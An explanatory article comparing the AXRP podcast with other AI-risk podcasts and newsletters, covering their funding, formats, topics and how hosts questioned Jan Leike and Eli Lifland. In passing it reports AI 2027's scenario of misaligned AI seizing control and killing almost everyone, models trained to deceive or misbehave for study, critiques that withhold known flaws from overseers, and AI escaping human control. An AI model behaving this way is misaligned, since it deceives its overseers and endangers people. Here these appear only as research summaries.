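# AXRP among AI safety podcasts and newsletters

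## What is AXRP and how is it made?

AXRP, pronounced "axe-urp" and short for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is a show in which the computer scientist Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their work on reducing existential risk from artificial intelligence. It began in December 2020 and had reached 59 interviews by August 2026. Filan publishes the transcripts on the show's website, axrp.net.

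"X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of an event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Human extinction is the clearest example, but a disaster with survivors would also count if humanity could never recover. A war that killed millions would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Filan (2021) opened an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano by defining x-risk in a common way, as the risk of something that would "incapacitate humanity" and limit its possibilities for development.

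AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. In *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes the aim for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a system that "does what we ask the way we mean it". The problem is unsolved, and by Patel's account, Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

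The AXRP episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) shows how alignment and existential risk are connected. Lifland is a forecaster who co-wrote AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario published in 2025. In the ending that he and his co-writers thought more likely, AI systems take over AI research, acquire their own goals and build successors that share them. Companies and governments come to depend on these systems, which kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other ending, the leading company slows down and builds aligned AI systems, though Lifland acknowledges that very few people might still end up holding power. Alignment would therefore not remove every existential risk. AXRP also covers risks that would remain, and an August 2025 episode was about people using obedient AI to stage a coup.

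### The interviews

An episode usually has one guest and covers one paper or research programme. On the *About* page, Filan describes conversations with researchers about their papers, while the site's front page has "research" instead of "papers". "Research" fits the catalogue better, because AI 2027 is a scenario with forecasts, and one short interview, with Anthony Aguirre, was about an organisation, the Future of Life Institute. Only two of the 59 interviews had two guests, and four researchers (Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy, Beth Barnes and Caspar Oesterheld) appeared twice, so 57 different people had appeared by August 2026.

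Filan's interview with Lifland shows how he questions guests. He began by asking what AI 2027 was and what it was meant to do. Then he asked how literally to take it, including whether the story was plausible, the single most likely course, or the median outcome, and in which respects. Lifland answered that the team wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, which still left many of the details improbable. For instance, the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to its own guess about the AI systems' final goals. Filan restated this at some length, saying that the rough shape and date of the trajectory were meant seriously but the specific events much less so, and asked whether that was fair. Lifland said it was, more or less, and added that the team had also tried to get misalignment and government involvement right at a high level.

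The same pattern of question, answer, paraphrase and correction recurs later in the conversation. Lifland's team was by then working on another scenario, and Filan suggested that it would reverse the approach of AI 2027's good ending, which had forecast what governments would do and engaged in "wishcasting" about alignment. Lifland called that a good way to put it, then qualified it. This method is slow, which partly explains why the episodes are long, but it lets listeners hear most of the important claims twice, once from the guest and once from Filan as he checks that he has understood.

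Near the end, Filan asked what listeners early in their careers could usefully work on. Lifland advised them to write a critique of someone else's work, or to pick the parameter in his team's forecasting model that looked most wrong to them and explain why.

AXRP's transcripts have headings and timestamps, and its episode notes link to the research discussed. The January 2026 interview with David Rein was about measuring the length of task an AI system can complete. Its notes, as reproduced on radio.at's *AXRP* directory page, link to eleven items, including a book about the measurement of temperature. Guests can also correct themselves in the notes. Oesterheld's second interview was about program equilibrium, the game theory of computer programs that can read each other's source code. Its notes include a message from Oesterheld saying that one answer, at two hours and six seconds, was wrong,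 and outlining the right one.

Conversations that don't fit the remit go to a sister podcast, The Filan Cabinet, where Filan interviews people about whatever else interests him.

### History and output

AXRP launched with three episodes, in which Filan interviewed Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch. Filan was then a doctoral candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI identified all three guests as its researchers in *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021).

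He has since made it alongside other work. Filan received a computer science doctorate from Berkeley in 2024 and was a senior research manager at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. He then joined METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. An earlier version of METR's *Daniel Filan* page listed him as technical staff working on risk assessment, but METR has since listed him as former staff. Rein, the guest in January 2026, is a METR researcher, and the interview was about METR's best-known measurement. Filan is an insider who knows the work well enough to ask about its details, but the podcast doesn't offer an outsider's cross-examination of the field.

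The table counts interviews by year, using the episode list on axrp.net and dates from podcast directories and forum posts. It leaves out four announcements on topics such as the show's merchandise store and Patreon page. Directories give slightly higher totals because the feed includes these announcements.

| Period | Main series | Short interviews (38.0 to 38.8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
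| 2021 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 2024 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 2025 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 2026, to 7 September | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 9 | 59 |

Episode 38 is a series of nine short interviews, numbered 38.0 to 38.8, that Filan released between November 2024 and March 2025. The full-length episode 39 came out in the middle of the run. On the forum LessWrong, where Filan also posts the episodes, the estimated reading time for the transcripts is 9 to 16 minutes for the short interviews and 53 to 89 minutes for the full-length episodes of the same period. Without the short interviews, which inflate the yearly totals, 2024 has 12 episodes and 2025 has seven.

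A full-length episode usually runs between one and a half and two and a half hours. Play Podcasts' *AXRP*, a directory page, lists roughly 100 hours of audio for the first 62 items in the feed, with most between 59 minutes and 2 hours 14 minutes. Short interviews and announcements lower that range. According to PodcastAI's *AXRP*, the five episodes from the summer of 2025 ran from 1 hour 16 minutes, with Samuel Albanie on Google DeepMind's approach to safety, to 3 hours 22 minutes, with the legal scholar Peter Salib on rights for AI systems. The four episodes from 2026 ran from 1 hour 47 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes.

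Play Podcasts also describes the releases as monthly. That is roughly the average over the show's life, but episodes come out irregularly. Five came out between 6 June and 7 August 2025, and then none until January 2026. There was an earlier gap of four and a half months between episode 26 in November 2023 and episode 27 in April 2024, according to the *AXRP* page on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. In February 2026 AXRP released episodes 48 and 49 three days apart. Episode 50, the interview with Lifland, followed five and a half months later, on 3 August, and was still the newest item in the feed on 7 September.

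Filan made light of the delay in his introduction to episode 50, saying "at long last" and mentioning that Lifland's group had already published a newer scenario, AI 2040. In the recording, Lifland describes the group's next scenario as unfinished, so some time evidently passed between the conversation and its release. That matters for a subject like AI forecasting, where numbers go out of date faster than arguments about methods and definitions. Readers who want a guest's current numbers will need to check the guest's later work.

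### Staff and money

Filan conducts the interviews, and paid helpers do much of the other work. Finan Adamson edited the show from February 2021 to February 2022 and stayed on as audio consultant. Jack Garrett, who wrote the opening and closing music, worked on the editing from March 2022 to October 2024, when Kate Brunotts took over. Amber Dawn Ace has helped with the transcripts since August 2022. Filan and Lifland recorded episode 50 at FAR Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley.

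AXRP's earliest grant on public record came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists $5,280 to Filan for technical support for "a podcast about research aimed at reducing x-risk from AI", with a payout date of 2 April 2021. This was about a third of one percent of the round, which totaled $1,650,795 across 27 grants. The money probably went on editing, since Adamson had started two months before, but the grant list doesn't specify the kind of technical support.

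The same report shows how small this circle was. Gleave, the guest on AXRP's first episode, was one of the fund's three regular managers, and Hubinger, the guest on its fourth, was a guest manager for the round. The other recipients included CHAI, where Filan was studying, and two researchers who later came on the show, Alex Turner and John Wentworth. The fund's early support is therefore weak evidence of how people outside the circle rated the podcast, though the grant was only $5,280 and these ties don't show that it was a favour.

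A later and larger grant from the fund, reportedly $44,802 for 18 episodes in April 2024, would work out at about $2,490 an episode. That figure would cover only one funder's contribution, so it excludes any money from other donors and the unpaid time of guests. It also doesn't show how much, if anything, went to Filan for the days of reading that a two-hour technical interview requires. The amount of work funded depends on what counts as an episode. Counting from episode 27, the first of that April, 18 interviews of any length run to January 2025, while 18 from the main series run to July 2025 and include a good deal more audio and transcription for the same money.

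The show's backers have changed over time. Its support page lists the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants as past funders. Filan thanked individual patrons and Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, in the closing credits of episode 50.

Those patrons subscribe monthly on Patreon, and others make one-off donations through Ko-fi. Depending on what they pay, subscribers may hear their names at the end of an episode or see the notes Filan prepares before an interview. Filan added new Patreon tiers in September 2024, and the directory podm8 dates the announcement to the 28th. He says he asks for contributions because they make the show less dependent on any one source of money and show him and the funders whether people find it valuable.

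## How do the other AI risk shows and newsletters differ from AXRP?

The outlets closest to AXRP have different owners. Charities with aims beyond interviewing produce the 80,000 Hours Podcast and the Future of Life Institute Podcast. Michaël Trazzi's interview show, The Inside View, and Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter were personal projects, as AXRP is. The Dwarkesh Podcast carries advertising, and its host, Dwarkesh Patel, also interviews people who have nothing to do with AI.

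### The 80,000 Hours Podcast

80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on doing good with their careers, and it employs the staff of its podcast. Its other services include the free advice and job listings in *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*. The podcast began in June 2017 with Robert Wiblin as its main host, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. For years AI was one subject among many, and guests have included the philosopher Peter Singer, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

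80,000 Hours now advertises its podcast as "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else". An older-sounding description further down the same page says the show covers the world's most pressing problems and how a career might help solve them. Guests may be academics, activists, entrepreneurs or policymakers, and the hosts ask them about the case for and against working on a problem. Filan also asked Lifland about careers, but only near the end of their AXRP interview.

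In *changes to the 80k podcast*, a forum post from late 2025, the person newly in charge of the show's strategy wrote that about 80% of episodes would be about AI for the foreseeable future. The team thought it could do the most for the long-run future by focusing on the arrival of very powerful AI, and that many influential people were having to make decisions about AI without a technical background. It therefore thought the show should help people decide what to do in their current jobs as well as which jobs to take.

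Some listeners objected in the comments. One had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the switch. Another doubted the strategy would work, because decision-makers who don't already care about AI are unlikely to start listening to a niche show about it. A team member replied that they had also begun to worry about the show being narrow and repetitive, but that it probably wouldn't return to its old range. AXRP is even narrower, but one of the complaints about repetition was specifically about non-technical talk of AI, and Filan is less exposed to that complaint because most of his interviews start from a different piece of research.

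The charity has also been trying new formats. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who joined Wiblin and Luisa Rodriguez as third host, told forum readers that the show had "fully embraced video". Mio's directory page *80,000 Hours Podcast* lists a mix of episodes for February 2026: nearly three hours with the researcher Ajeya Cotra on AI companies' plans to use AI to make AI safe, a 25-minute piece on forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, and a repeat of an old interview about depression and evolution.

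The *80,000 Hours Podcast* releases episodes more often than AXRP. Play Podcasts counted 26 in 2026 by early June, although these may include repeats and readings of articles, while AXRP had released four by early September. The two shows' episodes are similar in length, with Play Podcasts giving a median of 2 hours 20 minutes for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. The newest episode listed on Radoxo is dated 11 June 2026, but the show probably continued into the autumn, since it had a new host and was releasing more than one episode a week, and the charity's AI careers page still linked to it in September.

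### The Future of Life Institute Podcast

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Gus Docker hosts and directs its podcast. Future of Life Institute's *Gus Docker* describes the show as part of a mission that includes grantmaking, education and policy advocacy. The institute pays for the show and has also asked listeners for donations. Play Podcasts' directory page *Future of Life Institute Podcast* dates the show to 2015, which would make it the oldest of the six outlets. Listener reviews quoted on Future of Life Institute's *Latest Episodes* praise an earlier host, Lucas Perry.

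Filan appeared on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast as part of the institute's grants team, with its president, Max Tegmark, and Andrea Berman, when FLI announced a $25 million grants programme for AI safety research. AXRP and FLI therefore have a working connection as well as a shared subject, and Filan later interviewed Anthony Aguirre about the institute.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns, which AXRP doesn't. In December 2026 its home page carried the slogan "Fighting for a human future" next to a "Take action" button, and its recent projects include a Pro-Human AI Declaration and an index of AI safety. Some of its podcast's titles read like campaign material. The 2 December episode, with Aguirre as the guest, was called *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, while Filan's titles usually consist of a number, a name and a topic. Titles are little evidence of how hard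 Docker questions guests, but Aguirre and Tegmark both appeared within three weeks, so the institute was evidently using the show to put its own case.

Several of the other guests that autumn came from well outside AI alignment research. Sherry Turkle talked about artificial intimacy in October. Another episode that month, listed with Future of Life Institute's *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*, was on a film about "AI-powered social erasure". Connor Leahy's November episode was closer to AXRP's subject. It covered what an incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had revealed about swarms of AI agents.

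The Future of Life Institute describes its podcast as weekly and says Docker aims to combine scientific precision with "accessible insights". The long-run average listed on Play Podcasts is closer to one episode a fortnight, with most episodes lasting between 48 minutes and an hour and a half. At least seven came out between 6 October and 2 December 2026, which is close to weekly. A listener with no background could start with any episode and would hear about news and policy sooner than on AXRP.

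### The Inside View

Trazzi has run The Inside View since about 2021. Its format is the closest of the five to AXRP's, with one interviewer talking at length to people who work on AI safety. Its guests have included Evan Hubinger, who has also been on AXRP, and Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk.

The only funding Trazzi has described in detail was a grant for his short videos rather than his long interviews. It came from Manifund, an organisation that funds charitable projects. Marcus Abramovitch counted $24,000 of spending in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, a September 2025 study of video channels that Manifund published. Trazzi replied that the right figure was $8,000, because the grant paid $2,000 a week and he had worked four weeks.

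Trazzi (2025) responded to the study in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, arguing that short clips and long interviews serve different purposes. He used Austin Chen of Manifund's list of three effects a video can have: introducing people to a topic, persuading them to act, or informing people who already work in the field. Trazzi thought that short clips were good for introductions and technical podcasts for informing the field, though a podcast sometimes prompts action as well. He said that one interview with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy led many people to join the campaign group PauseAI.

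In the same essay, Trazzi compared researchers with new ideas to prospectors, and podcasters to messengers who spread the word about where the gold is. He wrote that he first heard about AI 2027 in Patel's interview with two of its authors, then read the scenario and later watched two videos about it, learning more each time. On this view, AXRP and the other shows partly complement each other, because someone who gets the outline from one may go to another for the detail. AXRP's interview about AI 2027 came out the year after the scenario, too late to be most people's introduction to it.

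It isn't clear whether The Inside View still releases interviews. Trazzi said in 2025 that he had recently been posting mostly clips from other interviews.

### The Alignment Newsletter

The Alignment Newsletter, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was a written digest of research. Shah summarised recent papers and posts on AI alignment, often adding his own opinion, and emailed the result to subscribers. It was meant for people in or near the field who couldn't keep up with all the published research.

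The Alignment Newsletter had an audio edition, the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, which Miles read aloud. AISafety.info, a site of introductory material on AI safety, lists the podcast among eleven shows with many episodes on the subject. Three others on the list are also audio versions of written work, rather than long interviews like AXRP's.

An issue of Shah's newsletter could cover several papers in a few minutes of reading, and readers could use it to decide which ones to open. On AXRP, Filan spends two hours discussing one paper with the person who wrote it. Newsletter readers got Shah's understanding of each paper and his verdict on it, but the researchers couldn't reply in the issue. An AXRP guest can correct Filan during the interview, as Lifland did.

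Shah, an early guest on AXRP, has since moved from CHAI to Google DeepMind. In June 2026 he gave the 80,000 Hours Podcast an interview lasting 2 hours 48 minutes, according to Podfriend's *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Metacast's *80,000 Hours Podcast* lists the subject as what it is like to run AGI safety at Google DeepMind, and where Shah disagrees with "doomers". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Judging by its title, the interview seems to be more about Shah's job and views than about any one paper.

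### The Dwarkesh Podcast

Dwarkesh Patel started the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2020 under the name The Lunar Society. He interviews scientists, executives, historians and economists as well as AI researchers. His guests have included Mark Zuckerberg and the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Patel asked to retell how Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion. The show is meant for curious generalists who don't mind a long conversation. Patel publishes transcripts with headings and timestamps, much as Filan does.

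Advertisers pay for Patel's show. The trading firm Jane Street sponsored one November 2026 episode along with WorkOS and Antithesis, two companies that sell tools to software developers, which suggests that many of the listeners write code. That autumn Grok Bot, a product of the AI company xAI, sponsored *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an episode partly about how anyone will know whether AI systems are aligned before they begin improving themselves. This doesn't show that xAI influenced the questions. But each show's funding could bias it in a different way, since Patel takes money from a company in the industry he covers, while AXRP's known funders are mostly grantmakers and individuals who want AI risk reduced.

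Patel also argues for his own views. One of his most popular essays, from June 2025, explained why he didn't think AGI was right around the corner. In November 2026 he announced that he had changed his mind. Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

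His argument compares AI research with mathematics. AI systems have become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and have solved famous ones, but they have shown little ability to ask deep new questions. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians care most about new concepts. AI companies mainly want to know which training recipe produces a better model, whether or not a theory explains it, so the same persistent search through well-defined problems would be far more useful to them. Patel added evidence that the process had begun, such as METR's finding, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before.

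Eleven days later he recorded a reply to readers' objections. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, followed on 27 November. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, and Erdil is at Google DeepMind. They disagreed most about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power, the improved systems find better ways still, and the loop runs long enough to compress perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

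Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless the companies slowed down substantially, but that he didn't think it likely that everyone would be dead in a couple of years. Patel had expected a debate, but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought, including the need for a plan.

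### Does Patel's show count as AI safety media?

Abramovitch left Patel out of his 2025 comparison. Chen, who worked on the project with him, wanted to include Patel because his channel reaches important people. Abramovitch answered that very few of the videos were about AI safety. He had also informally asked a number of people to name AI safety YouTubers, and nobody had named Patel.

That survey is weak support because it tested whether people categorized Patel as an "AI safety YouTuber", and someone can learn a good deal about AI risk from an interviewer they would never describe that way. Abramovitch also applied his objection inconsistently. He included The Cognitive Revolution, which AISafety.info lists with Patel's show among podcasts where only a smaller number of episodes cover AI safety. His method could have handled shows that cover a mix of topics, since it weighted audience quality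 and message separately. Patel might have scored high on audience quality and low on message.

Abramovitch's description was reasonable in 2025 for the show's whole run, but it is out of date for late 2026. Between 11 September and 27 November 2026, Patel released at least six items about AI automating its own development or escaping human control. In one of them, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Patel remains a general interviewer, though, and could turn to another subject next month.

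### The six outlets compared

| Outlet | Maker | Funding | Format | Usual guest | Intended audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXRP | Daniel Filan, with paid help | Grants, patrons and one-off donations | Interviews, usually 1.5 to 2.5 hours, with transcripts | A researcher, on one paper or programme | People who want research in detail | Irregular; episode 50 came out in August 2026 |
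| 80,000 Hours Podcast | 80,000 Hours, with three hosts | The charity's own budget | Interviews, median 2 hours 20 minutes, plus essays and readings | Researchers, policymakers, activists, entrepreneurs | People choosing careers, and decision-makers facing AI | Active in June 2026, and probably since |
| Future of Life Institute Podcast | FLI, with Gus Docker as host | The institute, with appeals to listeners | Interviews, mostly 48 to 92 minutes | Researchers, campaigners, writers | General public | Active in December 2026 |
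| The Inside View | Michaël Trazzi | Manifund grant for short videos; unclear for interviews | Long interviews, with short clips alongside | AI safety researchers and communicators | People in or near the field | Unclear since 2025 |
| Alignment Newsletter | Rohin Shah; audio by Robert Miles | No separate funder known | Written summaries of research, also read aloud | None | Researchers short of time | Stopped in 2022 |
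| Dwarkesh Podcast | Dwarkesh Patel and a small team | Advertising | Long interviews, debates and narrated essays, with transcripts | Scientists, executives, historians, AI researchers | Curious generalists, many of them technical | Active in November 2026 |

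## Is AXRP the most technical of them?

AXRP has a reputation as the most technical of these shows, though there is little written evidence for it. *What are your recommendations for technical AI alignment podcasts?* (Gaensbauer, 2022) got four replies on the EA Forum in May 2022, and three of them named AXRP. The fourth suggested The Inside View as well as the shows others had mentioned. Respondents also recommended the audio edition of the Alignment Newsletter and two general machine-learning podcasts, The Gradient and Towards Data Science. Nobody named the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the Future of Life Institute Podcast or Patel's show.

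The thread has only four replies, all from one community, and is evidence of little more than that AXRP came readily to mind. Each person could read the earlier answers before posting, and nobody ranked the shows or said why AXRP counted as technical. AXRP had also released only 13 interviews by the end of 2021, so most of its current catalogue came later.

Wiblin interviewed Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2023, shortly after Leike had been on AXRP. During the interview, Wiblin told listeners that the AXRP episode covered the questions people would have if they already worked in AI safety, and that he would concentrate on what outsiders might ask, "in the interest of product differentiation". In his introduction, he described the interview as "technical without being very technical".

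Whether AXRP deserves its reputation as the most technical depends on what "technical" means. Here it means concerned with the methods, definitions, mathematics and experiments of research, as opposed to policy, careers or news. A show can be technical in its subjects, in the questions its host asks, or both.

### What the episodes are about

The table sorts AXRP's 59 interviews by main subject, using Filan's published episode list plus episode 50. The sorting is based mostly on titles, so someone who had listened to every episode would probably move a few.

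| Main subject | To the end of 2023 | Since 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and mathematics | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Machine-learning experiments and measurement | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Alignment concepts and research plans | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Forecasting | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Law, governance and society | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| All | 27 | 32 | 59 |

Thirty-four of the interviews, or 58%, are about theory or experiments. Some of the theory is far more technical than anything a general podcast would cover. Vanessa Kosoy's two episodes are about infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and act when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Two other episodes are about singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. The experimental episodes include one on whether a neural network has learned to look ahead and one on "model organisms", AI systems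 that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them.

The third group is harder to classify. It includes Paul Christiano on existential risk and Leike on OpenAI's plan, conversations that discuss methods but mostly aren't about a theorem or an experiment. Counting this group as technical too would raise the share to 76%.

The mix of topics has changed since 2024, but the show hasn't become clearly less technical. Theory and experiments made up 15 of the first 27 interviews and 19 of the next 32, nearly the same share, though experiments have largely replaced theory. The bigger change is that general arguments about alignment have become rare, while interviews on law, governance and society rose from one to nine. Four of those nine belong to the series of short interviews, including one with Shakeel Hashim on AI journalism. The full-length ones include Gabriel Weil on suing AI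 companies and Guive Assadi on property rights for AI systems.

The most recent episodes lean further toward non-technical subjects. Of the seven interviews numbered 44 to 50, three are about law or politics. Only two are about experiments or mathematics, one on METR's time horizons and one on program equilibrium. Seven episodes are too few to establish a trend, especially for a show released so irregularly.

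Some episodes could be sorted differently. Jeffrey Ladish's episode on AI security is under governance but could be under experiments. David Duvenaud's covers both tests for sabotage and society after AGI, and the time-horizon episode could count as forecasting. Moving all three would lower the combined number of theory and experiment episodes by only one.

It's also hard to tell from a title how demanding the conversation is. Assadi argued that AI systems which owned property would have reason not to rob or kill people, because that would undermine a system they too relied on. Filan spent two hours on this, and radio.at lists topics ranging from coordination between agents that can't communicate to the British settlers in Tasmania. The episode examines the argument in detail but needs no mathematics. The next episode was on program equilibrium, with a segment called "Are ϵGroundedπBots inefficient?"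 These bots are programs that decide what to do by running the other player's code, with a small random chance of skipping the simulation so that two of them don't simulate each other forever.

A similar count for the 80,000 Hours Podcast would give a very different result, at least for its earlier years. In 2023, Wiblin expected about half of the next year's episodes to have nothing to do with AI.

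### Jan Leike on AXRP and the 80,000 Hours Podcast

Leike's two interviews make a good comparison because he explained the same plan in both, within weeks of its announcement. OpenAI wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, make sure it was trustworthy, and then use it to work out how to align superintelligence. It gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time, so the interviews are now more useful for comparing the hosts than for learning about the state of alignment research.

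In *24*, Filan (2023) talked to Leike for a little over two hours. Wiblin talked to him for longer, and was 2 hours 26 minutes in when he turned to jobs on Leike's team for what he called the final half hour or so.

By a rough count that leaves out jokes and one-word prompts, Filan asked about 60 questions, and three-quarters of them were about how the plan would work. Most of the others were about the team's size, its deadline and its relations with other teams and companies. Wiblin asked a similar number before turning to jobs, and about three-fifths of those were about how the plan would work. Other readers might classify some questions differently, but the episode timestamps give similar proportions. In AXRP's *24* (2023), sections about the plan itself take up about 94 of 126 minutes. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, they take up about 86 of the first 146 minutes, and the share falls to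 roughly half when the discussion of jobs is included.

The hosts differed more in what they did with an answer than these figures suggest. Both interviews covered a test called the discriminator-critique gap. Researchers train a language model to tell good computer code from code with a planted flaw, and ask another version of the same model to write a critique of the code. If the first version often detects flaws that the second leaves out of its critiques, the model has information about the code that doesn't reach the people who rely on it.

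Wiblin asked how Leike could know that both versions were aware of the flaw. Leike answered that they would share an underlying model, and explained why the test was promising. Wiblin then summed up the whole plan in plain language and asked whether he had it right.

Companies already train models on human ratings, and one worry is that this rewards answers that merely sound good. Filan suggested that the new method might fail in the same way, with the model learning to write critiques that sound good and to detect things that only seem like problems. Leike called the concern valid and proposed measuring it by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the method caught it. He added that this test needs no expert to supply the right answers.

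Filan pointed out that the test still needed a model that detected actual problems. Leike replied that researchers could have an AI system plant the flaws, and would then know which version was worse. After another question, he partly withdrew this, saying he probably shouldn't have used the phrase "ground truth", since people would still have to judge whether the altered version was really worse. AXRP's listeners heard about a weakness in the test that Wiblin's didn't.

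Even so, Wiblin's listeners got some technical details that weren't in the AXRP interview. Leike told them that in an experiment on summaries, AI-written critiques had helped people find 50% more flaws. Both audiences heard that OpenAI had automatically generated explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, an older model, but only Wiblin's heard that the model had about 300,000 neurons.

The hosts also treated governance differently. Filan asked how far the team's techniques would help outside auditors. Wiblin, partly on behalf of his audience, asked what gave OpenAI the right to build artificial general intelligence without democratic input, and whether releasing ChatGPT had made human extinction more likely. Leike thought it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later. Someone deciding how far to trust OpenAI might well have found that more useful than the exchange about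 critiques.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the two shows usually differ, because Wiblin avoided specialist questions knowing that AXRP had covered them.

### AI 2027 and its forecasting model

Filan's interview with Eli Lifland about AI 2027 lasted 2 hours 40 minutes. They spent 57 consecutive minutes on why the scenario has superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and about six minutes on advice for working in forecasting.

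The forecast starts from METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Lifland's team compares time horizons with "effective compute", the computing power used to train the leading model, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. On an exponential trend, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same number of tenfold increases in effective compute, while on a superexponential trend each doubling takes fewer than the one before.

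If each doubling of the time horizon takes 90% as much as the last, then infinitely many doublings take ten times as much as the first, so the time horizon becomes infinite at a definite point. At 99%, the total is a hundred times as much. Lifland said that the original model used 90% simply because it seemed "roughly reasonable". The model gave 45% weight to a superexponential trend, 45% to an exponential one and 10% to something slower. He has since raised the weight on the superexponential trend to 90%.

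Filan asked why anyone should expect the trend to bend upwards. Lifland's main reason was that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length, and an exponential trend never reaches that point. Filan replied that METR bases its task lengths on people who succeeded. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour, while an AI system manages it 30% of the time. The system's time horizon would be below an hour, although it does far better than most people. Lifland agreed that the definition was unintuitive in places, and said he preferred one that assumed the person would always finish eventually.

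Filan then asked how solid the forecast was, since someone with different intuitions could perhaps fit the past data just as well and get an infinite time horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland said this was "an unavoidable problem" until forecasters found a trend they could agree on. He was conceding that the scenario's best-known number depends heavily on its makers' judgement, an important point that a listener can understand without following all the mathematics.

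Lifland also explained a mistake in the original model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research at a given moment, software progress would go twice as fast from then on. This left out diminishing returns, which set in as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Correcting the error was one reason his team's forecasts moved later.

The newer model has two especially important numbers, M and β. A tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^M, mainly because better AI is better at choosing experiments. To produce another tenfold gain, the accumulated stock of research has to grow by a factor of 10^β. If M is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating. With M at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies research effort by ten, but the next gain requires only about three times the stock of research. Lifland estimates M partly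 from surveys about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones. He called for more work on measuring M because almost nobody has studied it publicly.

Docker discussed some of the same topics with Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. The topics listed with Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)* include automated coding, how much AI could speed up AI research, forecasting, transparency, and whether AI is inherently risky. The first nine minutes are about why AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution, whereas Filan never asked Lifland to argue that AI was important. A list of topics doesn't show how closely Docker questioned the forecast, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Leike interviews.

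### Exceptions and rivals

Among the interview shows, AXRP has the best claim to be the most technical about AI alignment. The evidence is strongest in the comparison with the 80,000 Hours Podcast, whose host more or less conceded that AXRP is more technical. It's weaker for The Inside View, whose format is closest to AXRP's. Patel also interviews AI researchers at length, and a single episode of his could easily be more technical than AXRP's interview about journalism.

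The Alignment Newsletter may have been denser, since Shah could summarize a paper's method and main result in a few paragraphs. But on AXRP, Filan can ask about an assumption that a summary would leave out.

This comparison excludes general machine-learning podcasts, though the people who answered Gaensbauer evidently thought some of them belonged in the same category. A show about neural network engineering can be as technical as AXRP without discussing existential risk.

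### The difficulty for newcomers

AXRP's depth makes it a hard place to start. When Leike listed four methods of overseeing AI systems, including debate and iterated distillation and amplification, Filan didn't ask him to explain them at that point. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Leike explained most of a similar list in a sentence each, saying that in debate, two AI systems argue while a person judges. That episode also has a segment of about three and a half minutes defining interpretability, labels and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

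Filan does explain some terms. He described induction heads, a simple mechanism inside language models, and asked Leike to define scalable oversight. But he doesn't always do this. Lifland explained the newer model, with M and β, for about eight minutes, during which Filan made one short remark. Filan then changed the subject without his usual paraphrase.

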